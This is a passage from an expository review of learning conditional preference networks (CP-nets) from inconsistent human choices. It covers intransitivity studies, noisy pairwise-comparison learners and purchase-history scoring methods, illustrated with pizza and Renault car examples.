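| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, without numbers. The wheels for neighbours in the table, such as A and B, look almost the same, so a person may just choose the bigger prize. The difference in the chance of winning between A and E is easy to see, so the same person may choose the better chance. That person would prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A.

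Tversky first tested 18 students and kept the 8 who seemed most likely to show cyclic preferences. Each of them then faced every pair of gambles 20 times over several weeks. Most of the eight showed the predicted pattern. In most trials they chose A over B, B over C, and so on down to E, but they chose E over A. Because he selected the students this way, the experiment can show that some people have cyclic preferences but not how common such preferences are.

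Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical Issues in Measurement*, questioned even the narrower conclusion. With a more suitable statistical test, only one of the eight students departed significantly from a consistent order.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences*. A person's majority choices can form a cycle although the person never holds a cyclic preference. Suppose our customer has three moods, each on a third of all days:

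- In the first mood, the order is pepperoni, mushroom, plain.
- In the second, it is mushroom, plain, pepperoni.
- In the third, it is plain, pepperoni, mushroom.

The customer has a coherent ranking each day, but over many days pepperoni beats mushroom, mushroom beats plain, and plain beats pepperoni, each two-thirds of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a weaker condition. If a person always chooses from some ranking, whichever one they hold at the moment, then for any three options

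P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The condition holds because whenever x ranks above y and y above z, x must also rank above z. The moody customer just meets it, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each of the three majorities were 80%, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of rankings could produce those majorities. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and data from more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the supposed cycles met the condition.

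Birnbaum replied in a 2011 comment that this method uses only how often a person chooses each option in each pair, and assumes that repeated choices are independent. A person who followed a cyclic pattern in some sessions and a ranking in others could pass the test. The evidence for stable cycles in individuals is weak, but it doesn't rule them out. The more useful lesson for preference learning is that a changing set of ordinary rankings can explain much of what looked like irrationality.

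### Can people describe their own preferences?

If people could write down an accurate CP-net, nobody would need to infer one from their erratic choices. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015) argued in *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* that researchers should test assumptions of this sort, such as whether people can describe their preferences accurately, in controlled experiments with people. Records collected for another purpose can mislead, for instance because cleaning them introduces bias. Deleting contradictory answers can make people look more consistent than they are.

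One design tests whether people's preferences fit a given mathematical model. Allen showed the instructions for a task of this kind in a 2016 tutorial on CP-nets. After making a series of choices, participants drew "a map of how you made your decisions" by filling in a blank graph and tables, which the experimenters had taught them to do using an example about sandwiches. The experimenters could then compare the map with the choices.

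Siler's doubts about whether non-experts can draw such maps rest on this work and on an unpublished master's project by John Fike. Siler gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how large the mismatch is. Its size also depends on how one measures it. In the tutorial's example, a net for desserts with two features leaves out one dependency. Adding the dependency takes a single edit, but without it the net disagrees with the person's true preferences in 4 of the 16 entries of a comparison table.

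Research on other kinds of decision has had mixed results. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people what they wanted from important decisions and later showed them a longer list. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they then recognised as relevant, and considered these almost as important as the ones they had thought of. Someone drawing a CP-net could easily leave out a parent in the same way.

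*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports five studies in which people made choices and described how they had made them. Compared with models of the choices, the descriptions were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. But describing a choice one has just made is easier than drawing a CP-net, which also requires rules for combinations one may never have considered.

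A more basic question is whether people mean their preferences in the way a CP-net interprets them. da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, compared four readings of a sentence such as "I prefer fish to meat":

- The strong reading puts every fish meal above every meat meal.
- The "all else being equal" reading, which CP-nets use, puts a fish meal above a meat meal when the wine and dessert are the same.
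- The optimistic reading requires only that some fish meal beats all the meat meals.
- The pessimistic reading requires only that some meat meal is worse than all the fish meals.

Thirty psychology students ranked eight menus, each combining fish or meat, white or red wine, and cake or ice cream. They also made 31 comparisons, one for each of the 28 pairs of menus and one for each of the three features alone. From each student's comparisons, da Silva Neves and Kaci derived general statements such as "prefers meat to fish". For each way of interpreting the statements, they then turned them back into a ranking of the menus and compared it with the student's own.

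The optimistic and pessimistic readings fitted best, and the strong and "all else being equal" readings did worse. This is only modest evidence against CP-nets as a description of how people think. One of the two criteria was how often a reading made a student's statements contradict each other, and a reading that imposes fewer constraints is less likely to produce contradictions. The study also had only eight menus, and each student compared each pair just once, so an accidental answer would have looked the same as a real exception to a rule.

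Data on human choices over options with many features could settle this question, but Allen's thesis, *CP-nets: From Theory to Practice* (2016), notes that such data are hard to find. Most tests of CP-net learners have therefore used simulated customers, whose preferences the experimenter designed to form a CP-net.

### What these rates mean for exact learning

The earlier calculation assumed that a customer took the preferred value of each feature 95% of the time, which is more consistent than people were in these experiments. It implies a reversal rate of 9.5%, well under half of what Hey and Orme found. Their rate implies that the customer departs from the preferred value about 15% of the time, which lowers the chance that twenty free observations of one feature all agree from 36% to about 4%. The chance that they all agree for each of ten such features is less than one in ten trillion.

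To have an even chance of a clean record over ten features, each observed twenty times, a customer could depart from the usual value only about once in 290 choices. If such a customer answered the same question twice, the answers would differ about 0.7% of the time.

Few people are likely to be that consistent, but the figures for gambles probably overstate how inconsistent people are about pizza. Experimenters often choose gambles that are close in value because they learn little from easy questions, whereas a customer who hates mushrooms may leave them off every time for years. Even so, one weak preference can keep an exact learner from getting the whole net right, because the learner needs consistent choices for every feature. If the customer is completely reliable about nine toppings but mildly prefers peppers, and takes them 60% of the time, twenty free observations will all agree only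 about once in 27,000 cases.

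## Can one model be fitted to conflicting comparisons?

A learner can often fit a useful CP-net to conflicting choices if the net doesn't have to agree with all of them. For example, if a customer chooses peppers in seven comparisons and rejects them in three, the learner can record a preference for peppers and accept three disagreements. It is difficult to decide which disagreements to accept and which to explain by adding a parent. Most methods that allow disagreements learn from pairwise comparisons.

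### Scoring a model that is sometimes wrong

Allen and colleagues give a net one point for each comparison it implies and take away a point for each one it contradicts. If the net leaves the two outcomes incomparable, it gets nothing. The net's fitness is the average:

fitness = (comparisons implied − comparisons contradicted) / all comparisons

The result lies between −1 and 1. According to Laing, Haqqani and Li used the same measure in 2017.

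Given ten comparisons, a net that implies six and contradicts four scores 0.2, while a net that implies four and leaves six undecided scores 0.4. The measure can therefore favour a net that leaves many comparisons undecided over one that gets more of them right. A net with complete tables implies or contradicts every swap comparison, so for these comparisons the best net is the one with the fewest contradictions.

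Trying every net is impractical with more than a handful of features. Allen's 2016 tutorial counts 488 possible CP-nets for three two-valued features, 481,776 for four and about 4 × 10^21 for six. Scoring a single net can also be slow, because each comparison may require a dominance test. Even nets with no arrows can be hard to fit. Lang and Mengin, whose results Allen and colleagues summarise, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any such net avoids contradicting a given set of comparisons.

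### A real dependence or a coincidence?

Suppose that the seven comparisons in favour of peppers and the three against are all swap comparisons, so the two pizzas in each differ only in peppers. Without a parent, the best rule is that the customer prefers peppers, and its score is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The learner now considers pepperoni as a parent. The ten answers might divide in any of these ways:

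| Pizzas with pepperoni | Pizzas without pepperoni | Best score with pepperoni as parent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for peppers, 0 against | 0 for, 3 against | 1.0 |
| 6 for peppers, 0 against | 1 for, 3 against | 0.8 |
| 4 for peppers, 1 against | 3 for, 2 against | 0.4 |

In the first row, the three refusals were for the only three pizzas without pepperoni, so a real dependence on pepperoni would explain all ten answers. If pepperoni made no difference and the three refusals fell at random, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 120.

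In the last row, most answers favour peppers whether or not pepperoni is present. Adding pepperoni as a parent therefore changes no prediction, and the three refusals look like noise. They might still have a cause, such as another topping or something the record omits.

The middle row is harder to judge. Making pepperoni a parent reduces the contradictions from three to one. If pepperoni were irrelevant, the refusals would all fall on the four pizzas without it once in 30 cases, which would be fairly good evidence if pepperoni were the only candidate. But with nine candidate toppings, each splitting the pizzas six to four and none of them relevant, there is about a 26% chance that at least one would look this convincing.

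The fitness score can't determine whether to add a parent, because adding one never lowers the best score a table can reach. The larger table can repeat the old preference on every line, and its best score rises whenever the majority on one line differs from the majority on another.

Larger parent sets make this much worse. Suppose nine other toppings vary at random across the ten comparisons and none affects whether the customer wants peppers. Any three toppings can occur in eight combinations, and there is a 7.4% chance that the answers agree within every combination. There are 84 ways to choose three toppings from nine, so on average about six of these sets will fit all ten answers perfectly. A learner that selects by score alone would choose one of them over the true model, in which peppers have no parent.

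### Waiting for enough evidence

A statistical test is one way to guard against false parents. Liu, Yao and colleagues used one in the first method to learn CP-nets from inconsistent comparisons, published as *Learning Conditional Preference Network from Noisy Samples Using Hypothesis Testing* (2013). As Siler describes the method, each recorded comparison has some probability of being correct and is otherwise the reverse of what the user prefers. The learner starts with the hypothesis that a set of features are not parents and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely under that hypothesis.

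The method uses a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected if two things were unrelated. Laing explains that the method tests each feature against all the others together. If it detects a dependence, it makes all the other features parents of that feature, fills in each line of the table by majority, and removes any parent that makes no difference.

This last step is unreliable when data are scarce. With five features, a table that has the other four as parents has 16 lines. If 15 of them correctly favour peppers but one mistaken answer reverses the sixteenth, all four parents seem to matter, and the method can't remove any of them. Laing notes that the method converges on the true net as the data grow, but that it doesn't suit small samples and may return a net with cycles. The published experiments used at most five features.

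Laing also found a mistake in the reasoning behind the test. Liu, Yao and colleagues assume that features are distributed independently, and derive an equality from this. For comparisons in which the preferred pizza has pepperoni and the rejected one doesn't, the equality requires any given combination of other toppings to be as common on the preferred pizzas as on the rejected ones.

Laing disproves this with two features and no noise at all. In pizza terms, suppose a customer always wants pepperoni and always wants peppers. The net implies five comparisons, and three of them favour a pizza with pepperoni over one without:

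- both toppings over peppers alone
- both toppings over a plain pizza
- pepperoni alone over a plain pizza

Peppers are on two of the three preferred pizzas but only one of the three rejected ones. The preferred pizzas tend to have peppers because the customer likes them, not because of any dependence between features. Laing gives a second counterexample in which one feature does depend on the other, and the equality fails there too. The equality would hold if the data were all swap comparisons, because the two pizzas in each comparison would then have the same other toppings.

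Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues (2017), in *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data*, do require swap comparisons. Their learner receives them one at a time and treats them as votes:

1. Each comparison adds one vote to the single rule it supports.
2. For each pair of opposing rules, the net uses the one with more votes.
3. Once a feature has enough votes, the learner looks for opposing rules with similar totals, since a close vote may mean that a parent is missing.
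4. If it finds them, it considers the parent that would improve the counts most, leaving out any that would create a cycle.

The method measures disagreement with standard quantities from information theory, such as entropy, which is 0 when the answers are unanimous and 1 bit when they split evenly. The seven-to-three vote has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Making pepperoni a parent would reduce the average entropy to 0 in the first row of the table above and to 0.32 in the second, but only to 0.85 in the third.

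Before it changes the net, the learner applies the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. In the form common in online learning, the best candidate must lead the runner-up by more than

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of observations, δ is the accepted risk of error, and the score runs from 0 to 1. With δ at 5%, the lead must exceed 0.39 after ten comparisons but only 0.12 after a hundred. In the first row, pepperoni would therefore become a parent straight away unless another topping reduced the entropy by about half a bit or more. The same evidence from fewer comparisons might not be enough.

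Strictly, the bound applies only to averages of independent observations. Entropy isn't such an average, and one person's successive choices may not be independent, so it is safer to treat δ as a rough guide. Still, a single contrary vote has less influence as ordinary votes accumulate. Laing reports that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and, under some conditions, is guaranteed to find the optimal net.

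### Setting some answers aside

A learner can also keep a list of exceptions. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (Labernia, Yger and colleagues, 2018) adapts Koriche and Zanuttini's method, which repairs its network after each counterexample. The new version first tries to explain a counterexample by adding a rule or a parent. If no parent would explain it, the learner puts the comparison on the list and ignores it from then on.

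This prevents the algorithm from getting stuck, but it still tends to add a dependence rather than allow an exception. Laing points out that the order of the counterexamples also matters. If a mistaken answer comes before the correct ones, the learner may build it into the net as a rule or a parent.

In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Inconsistent Examples*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) choose all the exceptions at once. They give each comparison a weight and look for a consistent CP-net that implies comparisons with the largest total weight. Suppose a customer chose pepperoni over mushroom five times, mushroom over plain four times, and plain over pepperoni once. These preferences form a cycle, so no consistent CP-net can imply all three. Dropping the last loses a weight of only one, and the pizza customer's original CP-net implies the other two.

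The method searches preference graphs, which have an arrow for every swap pair, and converts the best one into a CP-net, rather than searching CP-nets directly. It uses branch-and-bound search, which decides one part of the graph at a time and abandons a partial graph once even its best possible completion could not beat the best graph found so far.

Liu and colleagues chose preference graphs because they think dominance and consistency are easier to test on them. Laing disagrees because the graph contains the same information as the CP-net and is exponentially larger. The experiments used three features, which give 12 swap pairs and 2^12 = 4,096 ways to direct them. Five features give 80 swap pairs and more than 10^24 ways, and ten give 5,120 swap pairs.

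A learner that finds an exact optimum can still discard accurate answers. For example, no consistent CP-net can imply all the preferences of the diner who matches wine to food, because no single change improves the second-best meal, fish with white wine. If the diner compares every pair of meals, the learner must discard at least one truthful answer.

The objective also has no penalty for extra parents. A false dependence wins whenever it rescues a little more weight than the simpler net.

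### Searching among larger nets

Methods for larger problems do not guarantee finding the best net. Allen and colleagues restrict the search to tree-structured CP-nets, in which each feature has at most one parent, because dominance tests then take linear time. They also show that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether any such net implies all the comparisons. Because of noise, usually none does, so they search for a net with a high score instead.

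Each net can be described by a short code made up of a sequence of n − 1 numbers, which fixes the arrows, and one bit for each feature's table. One bit is enough because a feature without a parent has only two possible preferences, and the preference for a feature with one parent must reverse when the parent changes. For six features there are about 1.1 million such codes, compared with 4 × 10^21 acyclic nets of all shapes.

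The search begins with a random code. At each step it evaluates the code's n² neighbours, which each differ from it in one entry, and moves to the one with the highest fitness. In 30% of steps it moves to a random neighbour instead, which helps it escape from nets that are better than all their neighbours but not the best overall. It restarts from a random net after repeated failures to improve, and returns the best net it found. With twenty features and a hundred comparisons, evaluating every neighbour takes 40,000 dominance tests per step.

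Allowing each topping only one parent strongly limits overfitting. In the earlier example with nine irrelevant toppings, the chance that any one of them explains all ten answers is less than 2%. But the search can still add a false parent that explains some of the stray answers, and the model can't represent a topping that really has two parents.

Allen and colleagues tested the search on simulated customers with 10, 15 or 20 features, using 100 comparisons per customer and noise settings of 4%, 8% and 16%. On average, the learned nets implied at least 75% as many of the recorded comparisons as the customers' true nets did. They also usually contradicted fewer comparisons than the true nets did.

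The learned nets may contradict less of the data than the true model does only because they fitted some of the noise or left more pairs undecided. The published figures cover only the comparisons used for learning, so they don't show how well the nets would predict new ones.

The noise was also heavier than the nominal settings. At the 16% setting, the simulation reversed 16% of the comparisons that the true net could order and added a random answer for 16% of the pairs that the net could not order. If a net orders a fifth of all pairs, only about half of the recorded comparisons agree with it.

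Haqqani and Li applied a genetic algorithm to the same fitness function. This kind of algorithm keeps a population of candidate nets, combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes, and repeats with the new candidates. Laing highlights the scale of their experiments, which had up to 100 features when no other study had gone beyond 25. Their method outperformed the 2013 hypothesis test and the 2014 branch-and-bound search, though it was slower on problems with up to ten features. The fitness function does not penalize extra parents, so any protection against them has to come from another part of the search.

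Haqqani, Ashrafzadeh and colleagues (2018) then tried the approach on passengers' past journeys through a city's transport network, in *Conditional Preference Learning for Personalized and Context-Aware Journey Planning*. They found that conditional preferences helped to predict which journeys passengers would choose, and Laing reports that the method again did better than the two earlier ones. This test is more relevant to practice than another simulation, but predicting journeys well doesn't show that the learned parents are the real ones.

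### Doubts about the published comparisons

These methods are hard to rank because their authors often tested them under conditions that favoured one method. The 2013 hypothesis test performed better than the exact learner of Dimopoulos and colleagues, but the data did not meet the conditions under which that learner is guaranteed to succeed. In some experiments, more than 90% of the time, the exact learner returned no net. Laing notes that in the one experiment where it succeeded more than half the time, it did better than the hypothesis test.

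The 2014 paper compared the two methods more fairly, using data on which both would return a net. The exact learner performed about as well as branch-and-bound, and sometimes slightly better. The newer methods are therefore useful because they can handle noisy data, and there is little sign that they learn more from clean data.

Laing has a different doubt about the two papers by Labernia and colleagues, which test their learners against the one by Guerin and colleagues. All three learners return complete tables, or should do so on these data, and a complete net always ranks one outcome of a swap pair above the other. Yet the published results show the older learner leaving some comparisons undecided. Laing infers that the learners may have been trained or tested on different kinds of comparison, which could account for part of the difference in results. The 2018 learner also had access to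 the whole set of preferences, while Guerin and colleagues' learner had only the answers to its own queries.

A later test-based method by Liu and colleagues, also from 2018, raises more basic questions. According to Laing, the published pseudocode clears the whole graph each time it turns to a new pair of features, which would erase everything learned so far. Liu and colleagues judged the method by how closely the graph learned from one part of the data resembled the graph learned from another, although two similar graphs can both be wrong. They gave results for only two users.

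### What a single net discards

Even a well-chosen CP-net records only which option won each vote. It contains the same rule about peppers whether the customer wanted them in 7 comparisons out of 10 or in 99 out of 100. That may be enough to recommend one pizza, but a restaurant deciding how many peppers to buy needs the proportion, because a net that prefers peppers would predict them on every pizza. The online learner of Labernia and colleagues counts the votes, but the CP-net it produces cannot represent the totals.

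A net learned from several people also doesn't show whether they disagree with each other or each answer inconsistently. Suppose ten customers each answer one question about peppers, with seven in favour and three against. Seven of them may always want peppers and the other three never, or all ten may want peppers 70% of the time. The best single rule is the same in both cases, and so is its score of 0.4. But if the restaurant asked everyone again, nobody would change their answer in the first case, while 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% would on average in the second.

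With the first group, the restaurant could learn each customer's taste and get every order right. With the second, knowing who is ordering doesn't help, and predicting peppers every time will be wrong for 30% of orders.

The net also doesn't record whether the same people break different rules. Suppose 30% of customers break the rule about peppers and 30% break the rule about mushrooms. If they are the same people, 70% of customers follow both rules, but if breaking one rule is independent of breaking the other, only 49% do. Counting the votes for each rule separately can't distinguish these cases, however many votes there are.

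## What can be learned from purchases that were not first choices?

Several methods learn a single model from a choice history, such as a customer's receipts, by assuming that people choose an outcome more often the more they prefer it. Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018), in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, state this formally. Behind the purchases is a hidden ranking, and each purchase is a random draw from a distribution p such that

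if o ≻ o′, then p(o) ≥ p(o′).

Buyers may miss their first choice because there are too many options to take in, an advertisement sways them, or their favourite is unavailable. A model can give any outcome some probability, so one odd purchase doesn't make learning fail.

Laing assumes full availability, fixed probabilities and independent choices. She attributes the variation in choices to circumstances outside the model. For example, someone who generally prefers rock may choose country music while studying.

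### When popularity misleads

The assumption rules out any steady influence that leads people to choose a less-liked option more often than one they prefer. Price has this effect on Laing's customer, who buys the cheaper sandwich most days. A learner that relies on the assumption will wrongly rank that sandwich first, and more receipts will only make it more confident in the ranking. This would mislead a shop that wanted to know how the two sandwiches would sell at the same price.

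Stock can have the same effect. Suppose that the pizza customer has twenty receipts, and that pepperoni had run out on eight of those days:

| Pizza | Purchases |
|---|---|
| Pepperoni and peppers | 9 |
| Mushrooms | 5 |
| Pepperoni | 3 |
| Plain | 2 |
| Peppers | 1 |

Under the customer's own rules, a pizza with pepperoni and mushrooms is better than one with only mushrooms. But the customer bought the mushroom pizza five times and never bought the better one, so the assumption that customers buy what they most prefer fails. A learner can't detect this because the receipts don't record that pepperoni was unavailable.

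### Scoring a rule from counts

Laing treats the counts as multinomial, the standard model for repeated independent draws with fixed probabilities. She represents uncertainty about those probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each outcome. Each parameter starts at 0.01, and each purchase adds 1 to the parameter for the outcome bought.

A rule u : x ≻ x′ counts as supported if outcomes with u and x have a higher total probability than outcomes with u and x′. The rule's score is the probability that it is supported, given the receipts.

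Take the rule that the customer prefers peppers on a pizza with pepperoni. Nine receipts agree with it and three don't. Two pizzas fall on each side, with and without mushrooms, so the parameters add up to 9.02 and 3.02. Among pizzas with pepperoni, the share θ that also have peppers therefore follows a Beta(9.02, 3.02) distribution, and the score is

P(θ > 1/2) ≈ 0.97.

Seven receipts support the rule against peppers on pizzas without pepperoni and one contradicts it, so the rule scores 0.99. A table's score is the probability that all its rules are supported, here about 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.96. Without a parent, the peppers table would have a single rule, with ten receipts for it and ten against, and would score 0.5.

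Laing doesn't assume that the rules in a table are independent, and estimates their joint probability by random sampling. But for two-valued features the rules are independent, because each line of the table concerns a separate group of outcomes, and in a Dirichlet distribution the split within one group is independent of the split within another. A program could therefore calculate the score exactly from beta distributions and avoid the sampling, which accounts for most of the method's running time.

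The score of a whole net is the product of its table scores. This product is an approximation, because different tables divide up the same outcomes in different ways.

This score, unlike the fitness measure for pairwise comparisons, can fall when a table gains a parent. A line with no relevant purchases scores 0.5, so each unseen combination of parent values halves the table's score. Laing also proved that removing a parent that makes no difference to the preferences never lowers the score.

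The starting value of 0.01 makes the score too confident when a line has very little data. The single receipt for peppers alone gives the rule against mushrooms on such a pizza a score of 0.99, higher than the score for nine receipts against three. With a starting value of 1, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.94, a more sensible order. Laing chose 0.01 arbitrarily and did not test alternatives. The setting also has a stronger effect in larger problems, because every outcome gets its own 0.01. These add up to about a third of a purchase with five features, ten purchases with ten features, and more than ten thousand with twenty.

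### Adding arrows one at a time

Laing searches greedily for a high-scoring net. At each step, the program calculates how adding or removing each possible arrow would change the score, ignores changes that would create a cycle, and makes the best remaining change. It adds an arrow only if the arrow improves the score by more than a small threshold, and removes arrows that no longer do so. The search always ends, but it may not find the best net.

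On the twenty receipts it runs as follows:

1. With no arrows, the tables score 0.82 for pepperoni, 0.5 for peppers and 0.99 for mushrooms. Their product is 0.41.
2. The best change makes pepperoni a parent of peppers, which raises the total to 0.78.
3. The next best makes mushrooms a parent of pepperoni, because twelve of the fifteen pizzas without mushrooms had pepperoni and none of the five with mushrooms did. The total rises to 0.94.
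4. No other permitted change improves the score, so the search stops.

The second arrow is backwards. In the customer's real rules, the preference about mushrooms depends on the pepperoni, but a net with the arrow pointing from pepperoni to mushrooms would score only 0.61. The learned net always ranks no mushrooms above mushrooms, so it predicts a plain pizza when pepperoni runs out. On the eight days when pepperoni ran out, the customer bought five mushroom pizzas and two plain ones.

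The problem comes partly from missing stock and partly from the definition of support. "No mushrooms" wins by fifteen receipts to five overall, although mushrooms win by five to two when a mushroom pizza is compared with a plain one. Strictly, a preference rule has to hold for every such swap pair. Laing adds the pairs together because their number grows exponentially with the number of features. A large majority in one pair can then hide the opposite preference in another.

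### Laing's simulations

Laing tested the method on 100 random CP-nets with five features and 100 with ten, generating 1,000 choices from each. She ranked the outcomes in an order consistent with the net and made the choice probabilities rise in equal steps from the worst to the best. This made the simulated customers' choices very inconsistent. With no ties, the favourite accounts for only 6% of choices among 32 outcomes and about 0.2% among 1,024.

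The best average results were:

| Measure | Five features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Swap pairs ordered as in the true net | 87.5% | 73.0% |
| True net's preferences that the learned net implied | 73.2% | 32.2% |
| True net's preferences that it contradicted | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Pairs on which it did not contradict the customer's full ranking | 96.8% | 98.8% |

Random rules would get about half of the swap pairs right, so the method clearly learned something, even in the larger problem, where there were fewer choices than outcomes. More data improved results on all four measures.

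The last row, which measures Laing's main aim, is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts every pair a net leaves unordered as a success. With ten features, a net with no arrows orders only 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, so it would avoid contradicting 89% of the ranking even if all its rules were wrong. The learned nets were also sparse, averaging at most three or four arrows for ten features. On new choices from ten-feature customers, they scored about 87% on the same measure, while the true nets scored 72%. A test set of 250 choices can't show the order of 1,024 outcomes, so a net that orders more pairs has more chances to contradict the test set.

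One run took about 39 seconds for five features and 24 minutes for ten. Starting from thirty different graphs instead of one took 85 hours for ten features and hardly improved the results. Laing concludes that the method needs a different way to calculate scores before it can handle many more than 15 features. The simulated customers met her assumptions exactly, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with prices or empty shelves.

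### Short codes for common purchases

Gimenez and Mengin (2024), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks: An Approach Based on the Minimum Description Length Principle*, use a different score, which favours the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. They describe a purchase by the smallest restriction under which it would be the best outcome, an idea they introduced in *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization* (2023). A good network should give common purchases short descriptions.

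The code for an outcome lists the features whose values are not the preferred ones, given the values of their parents. Take the net that exact learning found from the customer's first three orders, in which pepperoni is always preferred, peppers go with pepperoni, and mushrooms go on pizzas without it. For a plain pizza, the code works out like this:

- The pizza has no pepperoni, which goes against the rule, so the code includes "no pepperoni".
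- It has no peppers, which is what the customer prefers without pepperoni, so the code leaves this out.
- It has no mushrooms, although the customer would want them without pepperoni, so the code includes "no mushrooms".

A forward sweep from "no pepperoni, no mushrooms" gives back the plain pizza. The codes for the twenty receipts are:

| Pizza | Code | Features in code | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
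| Pepperoni and peppers | none needed | 0 | 9 |
| Mushrooms | no pepperoni | 1 | 5 |
| Pepperoni | no peppers | 1 | 3 |
| Plain | no pepperoni, no mushrooms | 2 | 2 |
| Peppers | no pepperoni, peppers, no mushrooms | 3 | 1 |

Encoding the receipts takes 15 features in total, compared with 23 for the best net without arrows. The full score also counts the bits needed to specify each code and the net. A table for a two-valued feature takes one bit per line, so the score penalizes unnecessary parents, which add lines.

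A shorter code doesn't always mean a better outcome. The mushroom pizza needs one feature and pepperoni with mushrooms needs two, although the second pizza dominates the first. The codes suit a customer who buys the best pizza available when something has run out, since that customer has more occasion to buy mushrooms alone. They fit less naturally with the assumption that people always buy better outcomes more often.

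The codes also do not prevent the reversed arrow. The net that Laing's search found can code the same receipts with only 12 features, because "mushrooms" alone is enough to code the mushroom pizza and "no pepperoni" is enough to code the plain one.

### How much data, and how much computing?

Gimenez and Mengin prove a bound on the number of purchases needed to learn a net whose average code length is close to that of the true net, or shorter. For n features with at most d values and k parents each, the number is

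O((d^(2k) / ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + k(ln d + ln(n + 1)))),

where ε is the permitted excess in average code length, as a fraction of the number of features, and δ is the probability of exceeding it. The number of features matters little. With two-valued features, two parents and δ at 5%, going from ten features to a thousand roughly doubles the bound. Going from two parents to five multiplies it by more than 64.

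The guarantee assumes that people buy better outcomes at least as often as worse ones. It covers only the length of the codes, so a net can meet it even if the arrows showing which feature depends on which point the wrong way.

Gimenez and Mengin also prove that finding the acyclic net with the shortest average code is NP-complete. They show that a fast method would also solve a known hard problem, removing as few arrows as possible from a graph to break all its cycles. In practice, they use a local search that adds, deletes or reverses one arrow at a time. After each change, it refills the affected tables with the most common value for each combination of parent values.

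### Ranking by the most important feature

Lexicographic preference trees offer another way to rank purchases. They compare two outcomes on the most important feature and consider the next feature only if the outcomes agree on the first, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who cares most about whether they leave now or next month. If they leave next month, the means of transport matters more than the destination, but if they leave now, the two matter jointly.

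A complete tree ranks every outcome, so a learner can look for the tree that gives past purchases the best average rank. For two-valued features and a tree without branches, Fargier and colleagues proved that finding it only requires sorting the features by how often their most common value occurs. In the twenty receipts, fifteen pizzas have no mushrooms, twelve have pepperoni, and ten have peppers. The tree therefore puts mushrooms first, with "no mushrooms" preferred, and pepperoni second. The mushroom pizza ranks seventh or eighth out of eight, although only one pizza sold better.

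With branches, the preferences about pepperoni and peppers can differ on pizzas with mushrooms, and the mushroom pizza rises to fifth. It can't go higher without pushing the bestseller down to fifth or lower, because the two pizzas differ in all three toppings. Whichever topping is at the root puts one of them in the top half and the other in the bottom half. A CP-net doesn't have this problem when it is used to complete an order, because the bestseller can be the best pizza overall and the mushroom pizza can be the best one without pepperoni.

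Fargier and colleagues loosen the restriction by letting a node contain several features, with a ranking of all their combinations. They also group the purchases into clusters of similar products and learn a tree for each cluster. The 2022 paper proves that the number of purchases needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, if the number of leaves and the number of features per node are limited. It also conjectures that finding the best tree is NP-hard in general.

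### Borrowing from Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network has the same form as an acyclic CP-net, but its tables contain probabilities instead of preferences. Khoshkangini, Pini and colleagues, in *Constructing CP-nets from Users Past Behaviors*, rely on this similarity to use existing learning software. They learn a Bayesian network for part of the model, then treat the most probable value in each line of its tables as the preferred one. If a customer buys peppers on 75% of pizzas with pepperoni, the CP-net lists peppers as preferred on those pizzas.

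They fix the rest of the structure in advance, with the feature most informative about a chosen target at the top and the target, such as the type of restaurant, at the bottom. For 18 people with at least ten recorded restaurant choices each, the best version predicted the type of restaurant with a precision and recall of about 0.71. For film ratings on a five-point scale, both were about 0.5, compared with the 20% accuracy expected from random guessing.

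Laing's main objection is that preferential dependence has a direction and probabilistic dependence does not. Suppose that 60% of receipts list both pepperoni and peppers and 40% list neither. A Bayesian network can describe this equally well with an arrow either way, but in a CP-net the direction changes the prediction. If peppers run out, a CP-net with the arrow from pepperoni to peppers predicts pepperoni alone, while one with the arrow reversed predicts a plain pizza. The receipts don't show which CP-net is right, and the methods of Laing and of Gimenez and Mengin would score both the same.

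### Predicting car options

Gimenez and Mengin tested their method on three sales histories from the car maker Renault, each covering one model over twelve months. They trained on 80% of the cars and used the rest to simulate customers configuring a car. The program went through the features in random order, recommended a value for each based on the values already set, and then entered the value the buyer had chosen. Accuracy is the share of recommendations that matched the buyer's choices.

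| History | Cars | Features | One CP-net | Three CP-nets | One CP-net converted from a Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27,088 | 48 | 84.7% | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| Medium | 14,786 | 44 | 87.2% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| Big | 17,715 | 87 | 91.1% | 92.8% | 90.1% |

The data contain nothing about the buyers, and few people buy enough cars to reveal their tastes. A single net therefore has to summarise the tastes of thousands of people. Dividing the cars into three clusters, with a net for each, improved accuracy on all three histories, but only if the program chose well between the nets. The best rule was to use the net whose recommended car had the shortest code. Choosing the cluster with the most similar cars gave 86.9% accuracy on the medium history, slightly worse than a single net, and choosing a net at random gave 63% to 75% across the three histories.

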